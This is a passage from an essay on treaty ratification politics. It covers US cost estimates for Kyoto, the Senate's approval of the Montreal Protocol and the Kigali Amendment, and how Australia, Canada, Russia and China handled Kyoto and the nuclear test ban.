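The Senate had asked what a climate treaty would cost, and in 1998 two parts of the government gave very different answers. In July the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998) that complying would cost $7 billion to $12 billion a year, about 0.1% of the economy. It expected the price of gasoline to rise by four to six cents a gallon and the average household's energy bill by $70 to $110 a year.

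The House Committee on Science had asked the Energy Information Administration (EIA), an independent statistical agency in the Energy Department, for its own study. In October, EIA's *Higher Energy Prices, Cuts in Fuel Use May Be Needed to Comply* (1998) announced an estimated compliance cost of $13 billion to $397 billion in 2010, or up to 4.2% of the economy.

In July 2002 a senior environmental official in George W. Bush's administration used the top of that range, telling a Senate committee that Kyoto would have cost up to $400 billion in 2010. Kerry and Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat who had sponsored the Byrd-Hagel resolution, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to explain the gap between the estimates. GAO's *Climate Change* (2004) traced it mainly to three assumptions.

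The most obvious difference between the estimates was their treatment of emissions trading. The Council assumed that American companies could buy cheap reductions abroad, including in developing countries, while EIA's highest estimate assumed that the United States would make every cut at home. Kyl had told the Senate that a dollar spent on pollution control goes further in developing countries, which is why trading saves money.

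The two agencies also measured different things. The Council modeled an economy that adjusts smoothly to higher energy prices, while EIA included the disruption during the adjustment, such as workers losing their jobs before they find new ones.

Finally, EIA expected the economy to grow by 2.3% a year from 1995 to 2010, while the Council expected 2.1%. Faster growth means more emissions to cut. The figures below are all for 2010, in 1992 dollars.

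| Study | Where the cuts happen | Disruption counted? | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | At home and abroad, including developing countries | No | $7–12 billion |
| Council | All at home | No | $54–60 billion |
| EIA | All at home | No | $72 billion |
| EIA | All at home | Yes | $397 billion |

When both studies assume cuts at home and leave out disruption, their estimates are fairly close. Allowing trading changes the Council's figure by a factor of five to eight, and including disruption changes EIA's by a factor of more than five. The difference in growth rates has a much smaller effect. EIA's published range is a little misleading because its lowest figure leaves out disruption and its highest includes it. With disruption counted throughout, the range runs from $96 billion to $397 billion.

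The estimates differed largely because they rested on different assumptions about how the treaty would work. The Council's number could have been about right if the trading rules had been generous and Congress had introduced the limits gradually. EIA's would have been more realistic if the treaty had been strict and energy prices had risen suddenly. In 1998 the negotiators had not yet settled the rules.

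These estimates also left out the benefits, which the Council declined to price. It did cite the economist William Cline, who estimated that doubling the pre-industrial concentration of greenhouse gases would cost the United States about $89 billion a year. If that loss arrived in 2060, one year of it would be worth about $3 billion in 2010 at a discount rate of 7%, less than the Council's lowest estimate of the cost of a year's compliance. At 2% it would be worth about $33 billion, well above the Council's estimate with trading but below both estimates for cuts made entirely at home.

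This comparison is rough. It overstates the treaty's benefit because Kyoto alone would have prevented only part of the loss, and understates it because Cline's figure leaves out any abrupt catastrophe. Still, the choice of discount rate changes the value of the benefit elevenfold, so it mattered even more than trading did.

### Why the negotiators agreed to it anyway

Hovi and colleagues wanted to know why the administration accepted a treaty that the Senate had all but said it would reject. In 2007 and 2008 they interviewed 26 people who had taken part in the climate talks or watched them closely: nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans. They first asked for each person's own account, then read out three possible explanations, each of which drops an assumption of Putnam's theory.

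One explanation was that other countries thought the Senate was bluffing. Putnam's basic account assumes that negotiators know what every legislature will accept, but a German interviewee recalled that most delegations believed a determined American president could override the Senate. Another said that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. The administration may also have misjudged the Senate, if it expected side deals with developing countries to change enough senators' minds. Skeptics replied that nobody who understood American politics could have mistaken a unanimous vote for a bluff.

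A second possibility is that the Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it, expecting the Americans to join later. Some Germans said they could not have gone home with something much weaker. But most interviewees doubted this explanation, because the Europeans had conceded so much to keep the United States in and few people in Kyoto expected the treaty to survive without it.

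The explanation that received the most support, and the harshest criticism, was that Clinton and Gore had given up on Senate approval and wanted to look climate-friendly. This differs from Putnam's account, which assumes that negotiators have no aims of their own. Several interviewees said the administration had no plan to get the treaty approved, and one American noted that Clinton could blame Congress for the failure. Others called this view cynical. They pointed out that Clinton and Gore cared about the climate, that the White House set up a task force to win over the public and industry, and that in 2000 American negotiators were still seeking a weaker version that the Senate could ratify. If Clinton had mainly wanted to blame the Republicans, he could have sent the treaty to the Senate and let them vote it down.

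Hovi and colleagues concluded that the interviews supported this account somewhat more than the idea of a bluff, and both considerably more than the idea that Europe was willing to go on alone. The interviews took place about ten years after Kyoto, when the outcome was known, and included nobody from a developing country. Europeans also had some reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Washington. But an administration can believe in a cause, know that it lacks the votes and sign in the hope that the votes will come later. If that is what happened, the distance of the threat influenced the signing as well as the refusal, because a promise for 2008 to 2012 required little of Clinton while he was in office.

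### Bush's rejection and the split between Byrd and Hagel

In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed the protocol. He said it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had raised both objections in 1997, and Bush cited its 95–0 vote as proof of a clear consensus that the treaty was unfair and ineffective. He also dropped his campaign promise to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants.

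Byrd disputed this use of his resolution. In a speech on 4 May, printed in the Congressional Record (2001), he pointed out that the Senate had never voted on Kyoto. He described the 1997 vote as a "dose of reality" that showed any administration what it would need to win the Senate's consent. He said the protocol still did not meet those requirements, but that Bush was wrong to abandon the negotiations because of its flaws.

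Byrd wanted Bush to seek a better treaty. He thought it should set modest targets at first and tighten them over time, and that China could begin with a light commitment that allowed its economy to grow. He warned that voluntary programs would not be enough, because the United States had tried them since 1993 and its emissions had kept rising.

Hagel defended Bush six days later, saying the president had "merely stated the obvious" because the Senate would never have ratified the protocol and Clinton had known it (Congressional Record (2001)). He proposed returning to the 1992 convention as a "strong base to work from" and cutting emissions through new technology and nuclear power. He and Byrd had written the resolution together four years earlier, but Byrd now wanted a binding treaty, which Hagel opposed.

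### Which of the Senate's reasons held up

The senators were right about China, though they underestimated how fast its emissions would grow. They expected China to pass the United States by about 2015, but it did so around 2006 and now emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide. China burned about half the world's coal in 2015, more than the 42% Byrd had forecast. Roberts predicted that India would also overtake the United States early in the century, but it has not. A treaty that never limited China would have missed the largest source of growth in emissions.

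But refusing the treaty did not lead China to accept an international limit in the years after Bush's decision. China first announced a peak date for its emissions in November 2014, jointly with the United States, and a year later it joined the Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own target. This fits Byrd's belief that Washington could get more from China by staying in the talks, though by 2014 China was also much richer and had its own reasons to burn less coal. The developing countries' argument about fairness also remains, because the United States has still released more carbon dioxide than China since industrialization.

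Nobody can check the forecasts of economic harm, because the United States never tried to meet its target. Its emissions stayed above the 1990 level in every year from 2008 to 2012, despite a deep recession. Some senators hoped to protect factory jobs by refusing the treaty, but American manufacturing still lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010. Those losses might have been worse under Kyoto.

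The scientific doubts have held up worst. Hagel had told the Senate that 18 years of satellite data showed a slight cooling. In 1998 researchers found that the satellites had been slowly losing height, which had distorted the readings. The corrected record showed warming. Since then the world has warmed by about 0.2 degrees Celsius a decade or slightly more, which is within the range of 1 to 3.5 degrees a century that Kerry quoted in 1997.

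### Leaving the 1992 convention

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, after Russia ratified it, without the United States. In 2016, Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, without asking for the Senate's consent, which he could do partly because its targets are not legally binding. Donald Trump took the country out in 2020, and Joe Biden brought it back in 2021. Trump ordered another withdrawal in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. Bypassing the Senate made it easier for presidents to both join and leave the agreement.

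On 7 January 2026 Trump directed the government to withdraw from 66 international organizations and agreements, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after the United Nations receives notice, so the United States cannot leave before January 2027. It would be the first country to do so.

The 1997 objections hardly apply to the convention, which requires no emissions cuts and which Hagel still wanted to build on in 2001. The Senate's approval of it in 1992 also shows that the threat's distance alone did not make a climate treaty unacceptable. In 2026, the low cost that had made the treaty easy to approve was not enough to keep the United States in it.

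Congressional opponents of climate agreements have also proposed a No Climate Treaties bill. To pass, it would need a majority in both houses and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate, and a later Congress could repeal it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid or a future president would need a new two-thirds vote to rejoin the convention. If a new vote is necessary, 34 senators could keep the United States out of a treaty that the Senate approved in less than a month.

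## The Montreal Protocol, a costly treaty that passed

Unlike the 1992 climate convention, the Montreal Protocol set binding cuts, requiring its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were used for refrigeration, car air conditioning, making plastic foam and cleaning machine parts. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Most of the deaths that the treaty's supporters hoped to prevent were decades away.

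Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Reagan (1987) sent it to the Senate on 21 December and asked for early approval. The Senate approved it twelve weeks later, on 14 March 1988, by 83 votes to none (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The vote suggests that a threat's distance is not enough on its own to defeat a treaty.

The treaty required members to freeze their CFC use at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. They would also freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, from about 1992.

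### What scientists knew

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom that destroys ozone survives the reaction and can destroy more. Some CFCs last a century or longer, so the damage would continue long after people stopped making them. In 1971, researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer and suggested that a 1% loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year.

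According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". As late as 1982, American delegates to the ozone talks said they would not have banned CFCs in aerosol sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. They suspected CFCs, but other researchers thought that shifting air currents might explain the hole. According to C&EN (1988), a chemistry magazine, a research plane flying south from Chile entered the hole on the day governments adopted the treaty and recorded about 500 times the normal level of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. The negotiators had agreed to halve CFC use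 before scientists had settled what caused the hole. By the time the Senate voted, the evidence that chlorine caused it was strong.

But few people live under the Antarctic hole. The threat to senators' own constituents was a forecast, and the best evidence of ozone loss above them came the day after the Senate voted. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, released its summary on 15 March 1988, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988). NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* reports that the panel found ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%. NASA had set up the panel in 1986 to check earlier signs of a worldwide decline, so senators may have heard such claims before they voted, but the panel had not yet confirmed them.

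The Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), a study of the treaty's costs and benefits, estimated that without controls the ozone layer would shrink by half or more by the end of the 21st century, and that this would cause about 3.7 million extra deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2075. The estimate assumed that CFC use would keep growing until 2050.

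Even the treaty's supporters described the harm as remote. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for a meeting with Reagan, said that many of the ill effects would "fall on future generations". But the harm was less remote in other ways. Americans knew what skin cancer was, and doctors had removed two skin cancers from Reagan himself, in 1985 and 1987. And no one could say, as some later said of global warming, that most of the victims would be foreigners.

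### The fight inside the Reagan administration

In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt cut of at least 50% and then their virtual elimination. This was more than some of his own officials wanted. Ten years later, in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, the Senate instead told Clinton what it would not accept.

Reagan's Cabinet was divided, with the State Department and the EPA wanting the full 50% cut. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, shows Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other agencies questioning the science and resisting any cut beyond 20%. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow who shared their doubts, warned that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

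The president's economists helped break the deadlock. In May 1987 Thomas Moore, a member of the Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 American deaths among people then alive or born by 2075. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987) put the cost at no more than $13 billion and the benefits at about 100 times that. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worth the money. The Council's opinion carried weight because the Council had a record of opposing regulation. In its talking points, it acknowledged that environmentalists had too often been "like the boy who cried wolf".

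On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Within a week he had initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody has fully explained the change. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Secretary of State George Shultz, and the National Security Archive thinks the economists' figures must also have mattered. It adds that the administration's conservatives were weak that month because Congress was holding daily hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal.

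The opponents had therefore lost before the Senate had a treaty to vote on. Republican senators received it from a conservative president of their own party, and no faction of his administration campaigned against it.

### Industry's choice without a treaty

American companies could expect regulation even if the treaty failed. In 1977 Congress had authorized the EPA to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger public health. The next year the agency banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays. Consumers had already cut their purchases of sprays by more than half, and the ban cost little.

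By 1987 the State Department was warning that, without an international agreement, the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs further in the United States alone. The Council argued in its talking points that foreign producers would then get "a free ride". American manufacturers were therefore comparing a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors with domestic limits that would bind only them. In Putnam's terms, the high cost of no agreement enlarged the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified. By contrast, senators who voted against the test ban or opposed Kyoto could expect US policy to stay the same without a treaty.

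Sunstein goes further, saying that the United States had essentially complied with the treaty before it existed. This overstates what the aerosol ban achieved. The treaty measured its cuts from 1986, eight years after the ban, so the earlier reductions didn't count toward them. The EPA also had to raise its forecasts because production in 1986 and 1987 had grown faster than it expected. The new cuts would have to come from refrigeration, foam, solvents and other uses that were harder to give up than spray cans.

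DuPont began to support an international freeze in 1986. Nobody is sure why, but Sunstein lists several likely reasons. The company was making progress on substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and it expected to do better than foreign rivals in the market for replacements. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move abroad. European officials suspected that American producers had already secretly developed the substitutes.

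A limit on CFCs could even make money for the companies that sold them. When supply shrinks, the price rises, and if the government gives the remaining quotas to existing producers, they collect the extra revenue. The EPA estimated that customers would pay an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion this way by 2000.

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had published its findings, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. The Senate voted between the refusal and the announcement, when DuPont, the largest producer, had accepted a treaty that would cut CFC production by half but had declined to stop making them.

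### How the treaty bound other countries

The treaty addressed several of the objections that senators later raised against Kyoto. It restricted trade in CFCs and halons with countries that did not join (Levitsky, 1988, *Ratification of the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a State Department memo). A company that moved its CFC plant to a country outside the treaty would therefore have trouble selling to members.

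The treaty also could not bind the United States almost alone. When he signed the instrument of ratification, Reagan (1988) noted that the treaty would take effect only if at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals, ratified it.

The treaty gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use up to a set level to meet basic domestic needs. They then had to cut it by half over the next ten years. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than 90% of the problem. The fund that helps developing countries pay for substitutes was set up in 1990, after the Senate's vote.

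Sunstein argues that these terms would have failed the Byrd-Hagel test, because the resolution required developing countries to make commitments in the same period as everyone else. That depends on how one reads the resolution. Developing countries still faced a ceiling during the grace period, which is roughly what Byrd and Kerry said they wanted from China. But a senator who insisted on equal cuts at the same time would have had to reject Montreal too.

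The treaty also scheduled regular scientific reviews, after which members could tighten the limits on the listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. This let governments start with a moderate limit while the science was unsettled. Senators were therefore consenting to future limits they hadn't seen, since only new chemicals would require an amendment and another Senate vote.

Those future limits came quickly. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out of CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). In 1990 the members agreed to stop using the main CFCs by 2000.

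### What the EPA expected to gain

The EPA published a draft of its cost-benefit study in December 1987, while the treaty was on its way to the Senate, and the final version in August 1988. In both, the EPA concluded that the benefits far exceeded the costs. The final figures, in billions of 1985 dollars, cover costs up to 2075 and benefits to Americans born by then.

| Policy | Benefits | Costs |
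|---|---|---|
| Freeze CFCs | 3,314 | 7 |
| Freeze, then cut by 20% | 3,396 | 12 |
| Freeze, then cut by 50% | 3,488 | 13 |
| The treaty: 50% cut and a halon freeze | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same limits in the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 |

A freeze alone would produce about 93% of the treaty's benefits. The extra 30% cut that divided Reagan's Cabinet would add $92 billion in benefits for about $1 billion in costs. Even acting alone, the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent.

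Almost all of the benefit comes from avoided deaths, each valued at $3 million, and the EPA discounted the future at only 2% a year. At 6%, it found that the value of avoided cancer deaths was still about 12 times the costs.

The estimate of deaths is the weakest part of the calculation. Moore's version explicitly assumed that people would not change their behavior, though many would surely have worn hats or stayed indoors as the sun became more dangerous. Even if such precautions had prevented nine in ten of the estimated deaths, the benefits at 2% would have been about 17 times the costs.

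The costs could also have been higher than the EPA's $21 billion estimate, which assumed that industry would adopt new methods quickly. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, later put the cost of the complete phase-out, a stricter policy than the one the Senate approved, at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. But even if the treaty had cost five times what the EPA expected, and officials had discounted at 6%, the benefits would still have been more than double the costs.

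The Montreal Protocol was costly, but its total expected cost up to 2075 was roughly what Kyoto would have cost in two to four years on the Clinton administration's most optimistic estimate. Senators were willing to accept a definite cost to prevent a distant harm, but their vote is little evidence of how large a cost they would have accepted.

### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

Sunstein compared the EPA's figures with an estimate for Kyoto by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Both cover only effects on the United States.

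| | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net result | +3,554 | −313 |
| Net result if only the United States complied | +1,352 | −325 |

Kyoto's benefits look small because Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03 degrees Celsius by 2100. It did not limit emissions from developing countries, and it could do nothing about gases already in the air. The $325 billion cost assumes emissions trading among the industrial countries. The cost would be $91 billion with worldwide trading and $852 billion with no trading.

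Sunstein points out that ozone loss and climate change were alike in many ways. Both came from long-lasting gases released all over the world, both would harm future generations more than the present one, and no country could solve either alone. Yet the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and voted 95–0 against the terms that became the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein concludes that American policy followed the costs and benefits that officials perceived at home. He claims only that senators had a rough sense of the numbers, not that they studied them, and he warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases.

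Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, object that the Kyoto figures leave out much of the reason to act. Both worked at the Congressional Budget Office, which Orszag directed. Nordhaus and Boyer had allowed for catastrophe by asking experts how likely 2.5 degrees of warming was to destroy a quarter of the world's income, then converting the answer into a smaller, certain loss and dividing it among countries. But warming might go well beyond 2.5 degrees, and a disaster in one region would spread to others. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emissions cuts as insurance, which people buy even when they expect to pay more in premiums than they will ever claim.

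Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a government official during the Kyoto years, rejects cost-benefit analysis of climate change altogether. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008), he argues that the problem is too uncertain and that nobody can put a meaningful price on ruined cultures or ecosystems. He also says that no agreed cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy, which he blames on a Congress hostile to regulation and a Bush administration with close ties to the oil industry. His title comes from Bush's reported answer when one of Magraw's staff asked why he wouldn't sign the Kyoto Protocol.

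Nordhaus and Boyer also discounted the future more heavily than the EPA did, so the table's columns aren't directly comparable. If a lower rate raised Kyoto's benefit elevenfold, as moving from 7% to 2% did for the climate damage estimate in the previous section, the benefit would be $132 billion. That is more than Kyoto's cost with worldwide trading but well below the $325 billion in the table. Montreal's benefits exceed its costs under every reasonable assumption, while whether Kyoto's do depends on how trading works and how much weight one gives to catastrophe.

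Magraw's objection weakens the numbers more than the explanation. Senators in 1997 talked about lost jobs, energy prices and China's exemption, which together amount to a belief that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little. They could have held that belief without reading any economist. Sunstein's comparison can't show whether they would have accepted a climate treaty with better terms. He thought such a treaty was possible. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), he argued that year that the benefits of a sensible climate agreement would greatly outweigh its costs.

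### The Kigali Amendment

The Senate approved a climate treaty, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in September 2022. The amendment, which governments negotiated in Rwanda in 2016, requires countries to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Many companies had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but trap hundreds to thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The United States must cut HFCs by 85% over 14 years, according to IBJ, an Indiana business newspaper.

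The Senate approved the amendment 69 to 27, five votes more than it needed. Democrats held only 50 seats, so at least 19 Republicans must have voted yes. The United States was the 137th country to ratify, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*.

The Kigali Amendment came before the Senate in circumstances like those of 1988. American chemical companies had developed replacements for HFCs and wanted to sell them abroad, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the main trade association of air-conditioner makers supported approval. Congress had already ordered nearly the same phase-down in a law of December 2020, so ratifying the amendment required little more of companies. The amendment gave China and India later deadlines but did not exempt them. Senators still voted unanimously to attach a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing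 country.

Kigali addressed the same danger as Kyoto but covered only HFCs, a small group of gases with ready substitutes. A senator could vote to phase them down without deciding anything about coal, oil or gas. The harm from warming was nearer in 2022 than in 1997, but a broad climate treaty still lacked 67 votes.

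## How legislatures outside the United States dealt with the same treaties

Several countries besides the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol or the test ban. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto for years, Canada ratified it and then left, and China, India and Pakistan have never ratified the test ban. But no legislature in these countries, or in Russia, voted either treaty down. In most of them the government decides whether to ratify, and the legislature either approves what the government wants or has no vote.

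### Australia refuses a target it expected to meet

Australia won easier terms at Kyoto than any other industrial country except Iceland. It could let its emissions rise 8% above their 1990 level, while the United States promised a 7% cut. Emissions from clearing land had also fallen sharply since 1990, which put Australia in a strong position to comply, according to the National Archives of Australia's *The 2002 Cabinet papers in context*. Roger Beale, who ran the environment department at the time, recalls in Pearls and Irritations' *Failure after failure* that ministers gave their chief negotiator, Robert Hill, a standing ovation when he came home. Australia signed the treaty in April 1998.

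On 5 June 2002 the prime minister, John Howard, told parliament that Australia would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. He argued that because the treaty left out both the United States and the developing countries, ratifying it would lose Australia jobs and send polluting industries abroad (Scoop, *Australian Hansard*, 2002). Japan had ratified the day before, but Howard pointed out that Japan imports its energy and Australia exports it. The cabinet adopted the same reasoning in July, although it noted that the overall costs "could be low", according to The New Daily's *Cabinet papers* (2023).

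The government promised to meet the Kyoto target even without ratifying, so Australia's industries would bear the cost either way. This makes Howard's argument about jobs hard to follow. Opposition senators made a similar point in the Parliament of Australia's *Dissenting report by Australian Labor Party, Australian Democrats and Australian Greens*, and added that only members would have a say in the next round of negotiations. Howard's best reply would have been that a government can relax a voluntary target if competing countries gain too much, and that later rounds would probably be stricter.

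Beale thinks Howard mainly wanted to stand by President Bush, who had rejected Kyoto in March 2001. Hill later said that Howard did not want to leave Bush to "take all the pain alone". Beale had worked on the policy that Howard abandoned, so he is not a neutral witness, but the timing supports his account. Officials were still preparing to ratify when Howard announced his decision, which surprised his environment minister, who was at a conference in Bali.

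In the cabinet's July paper, two ministers worried about competitors who would not face the same costs. They accepted that some effects of climate change would reach Australia whatever anyone did, and ministers did not defend the refusal by calling climate change remote.

The Australian parliament did not refuse the Kyoto Protocol either. In Australia, ministers ratify treaties without needing parliament's consent. On 1 April 2004 the Senate, where the opposition parties together had a majority, passed a bill that would have required the government to ratify the protocol. The Parliament of Australia's *Kyoto Protocol Ratification Bill 2003* page shows that the bill lapsed that August without a vote in the House of Representatives, which Howard's coalition controlled.

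Labor won the election of November 2007, and Kevin Rudd signed the instrument of ratification on 3 December, the day he took office. In *Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol*, Rudd (2007) called this his government's first official act. The United Nations received the instrument on 12 December. A new American president could not have acted so quickly, because the Senate would have had to consent first.

### Canada ratifies and then leaves

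Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, did not need a vote either. He told the House of Commons in November 2002 that "the debate is a courtesy", according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca (2002). Joe Clark, the Progressive Conservative leader, accepted that global warming was a serious problem, but complained that the government wanted members to approve the treaty before they could debate a plan for carrying it out or hear from the provinces.

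The Commons approved ratification on 10 December by 195 votes to 77 (*Lawmakers Endorse Kyoto Protocol*, Los Angeles Times, 2002). The Senate also voted in favor, and the government ratified the treaty a week later.

Clark's complaint turned out to be justified. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, or an average of 558 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012. The government itself forecast that Canada would exceed its five-year total by 802 million tonnes, or about 160 million tonnes a year, according to *Kyoto Obligations*, an assessment by NRTEE, a federal advisory body. That is 29% over the limit. The government expected its main new rule for cars and trucks to save 0.45 million tonnes by 2012, according to the Pembina Institute's *New government report illustrates weakness of federal climate policy*.

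Parliament had tried to force the government to do more. In 2007 the opposition parties, which outnumbered Stephen Harper's Conservative government in the Commons, passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act. It required the government to publish a yearly plan for meeting the target. The government admitted in its plans that it would miss the target, and in 2008 a federal judge ruled that the courts could not enforce the duty. The Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development (2012), who audits environmental policy for Parliament, found that the government had not complied with the act. Canada had a law to carry out the treaty but not the taxes, regulations or spending that would have cut emissions. Parliament repealed the act in 2012, after Harper's party had won a majority.

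Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. According to *Canada out of Kyoto* in Maclean's, he said that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and that staying would cost Canadians $14 billion, or $1,600 for every family. The money would have bought spare emission allowances from other countries, as Kyoto did not impose fines. Kent compared meeting the target at home to taking every vehicle off Canada's roads. The comparison shows how far behind Canada was by 2011, but not what meeting the target would have cost if the government had started in 2002.

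The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, one year after Canada gave notice, according to the UNFCCC (2014), the United Nations climate secretariat. This was sixteen days before the end of the period in which Canada had promised to cut its emissions.

### Russia's deciding vote on Kyoto

Kyoto could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%, so the other industrial countries could reach only about 47% without them. Once Bush rejected the treaty, it could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

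Russia could also expect to make money. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could sell its unused allowance to countries that needed more. Bush's decision had reduced the value of this surplus, because the United States would probably have been the largest buyer.

President Vladimir Putin was slow to commit Russia to the Kyoto Protocol, and his economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against it, arguing that it would hold back Russia's growth. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Putin said that this could only help Russia's attitude to Kyoto. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the treaty on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house, the Federation Council, approved it five days later by 139 to 1.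 The United Nations received the ratification on 18 November 2004, and Kyoto took effect ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

This sequence is better evidence of bargaining than of fear of climate change, because Russia faced the same distant danger before and after the trade deal. The treaty offered Russia immediate gains and required almost nothing of it, so the vote cannot show whether the Duma would have accepted a real burden.

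Ratification is a poor guide to how these three countries performed:

| Country | Ratified Kyoto | Limit for 2008–2012 (share of 1990 level) | Emissions (share of 1990 level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | December 2007 | 108% | 104% |
| Canada | December 2002 | 94% | 121% (forecast) |
| Russia | November 2004 | 100% | about two-thirds |

Australia stayed outside the Kyoto Protocol for most of the decade but still met its emissions target, helped by generous terms. Canada missed its target by a wide margin, though it was a member for ten years.

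### Russia approves the test ban, then revokes its approval

The Russian parliament was able to obstruct treaties in the 1990s. In his mid-1999 paper *Implementing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Cirincione recounts that the Duma twice scheduled a vote on START II and dropped it, first after the United States bombed Iraq and again after it bombed Yugoslavia. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, told him that members would try again "if the US doesn't bomb any more countries". The test ban had to wait until the Duma had dealt with START II.

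The Russian Duma approved both treaties within eight days in April 2000, soon after Putin won the presidency. The test ban passed on 21 April by 298 votes to 74, with three abstentions (Bleek, 2000, *Russian Duma Approves Test Ban Treaty*). The Irish Times saw the result as a sign of Putin's control over a chamber that had quarreled with his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin (*Duma ratifies nuclear test ban treaty at Putin's behest*).

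Russia also stood to gain from the timing. The US Senate had rejected the treaty six months earlier, and a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to open in New York. Russian lawmakers said ratifying the treaty gave their country a moral edge over the United States, according to CBS News' *Russia Approves Test Ban Treaty*. Russia gave up little by ratifying, because the ban would not take effect until the United States and the other named countries had ratified it too.

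On 5 October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could "mirror" the American position by revoking its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Duma voted for this on 18 October by 415 to 0, and the Federation Council on 25 October by 156 to 0. Putin signed the law on 2 November. The Kremlin (2023) said the law would "restore parity of obligations" with the United States. Meduza's *Russia's Federation Council approves bill to withdraw ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test* (2023) reports that Valentina Matvienko, the council's speaker, had told members the treaty would remain "a sham" until Washington acted.

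Russia is still a signatory, and officials said it would keep operating its monitoring stations and would not test unless the United States did. Kuramitsu (2023), in *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, notes that no country had revoked its ratification of the test ban before. The two votes were unanimous and came within three weeks of the president's suggestion, so they are almost no evidence of what individual members thought about nuclear testing.

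### How China approves a treaty, and why it has not approved this one

China signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Under a 1990 law, the State Council, China's cabinet, reviews an important treaty after signing and sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. This committee of about 170 members does the legislature's work between the annual sessions of the full congress, which has nearly 3,000 members. If a majority of the committee agrees, the president ratifies the treaty.

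In China, less important agreements need only the State Council's approval. China joined the Kyoto Protocol this way in August 2002, so the United Nations lists it as having "approved" the treaty instead of ratifying it. The protocol set no limit on China's emissions.

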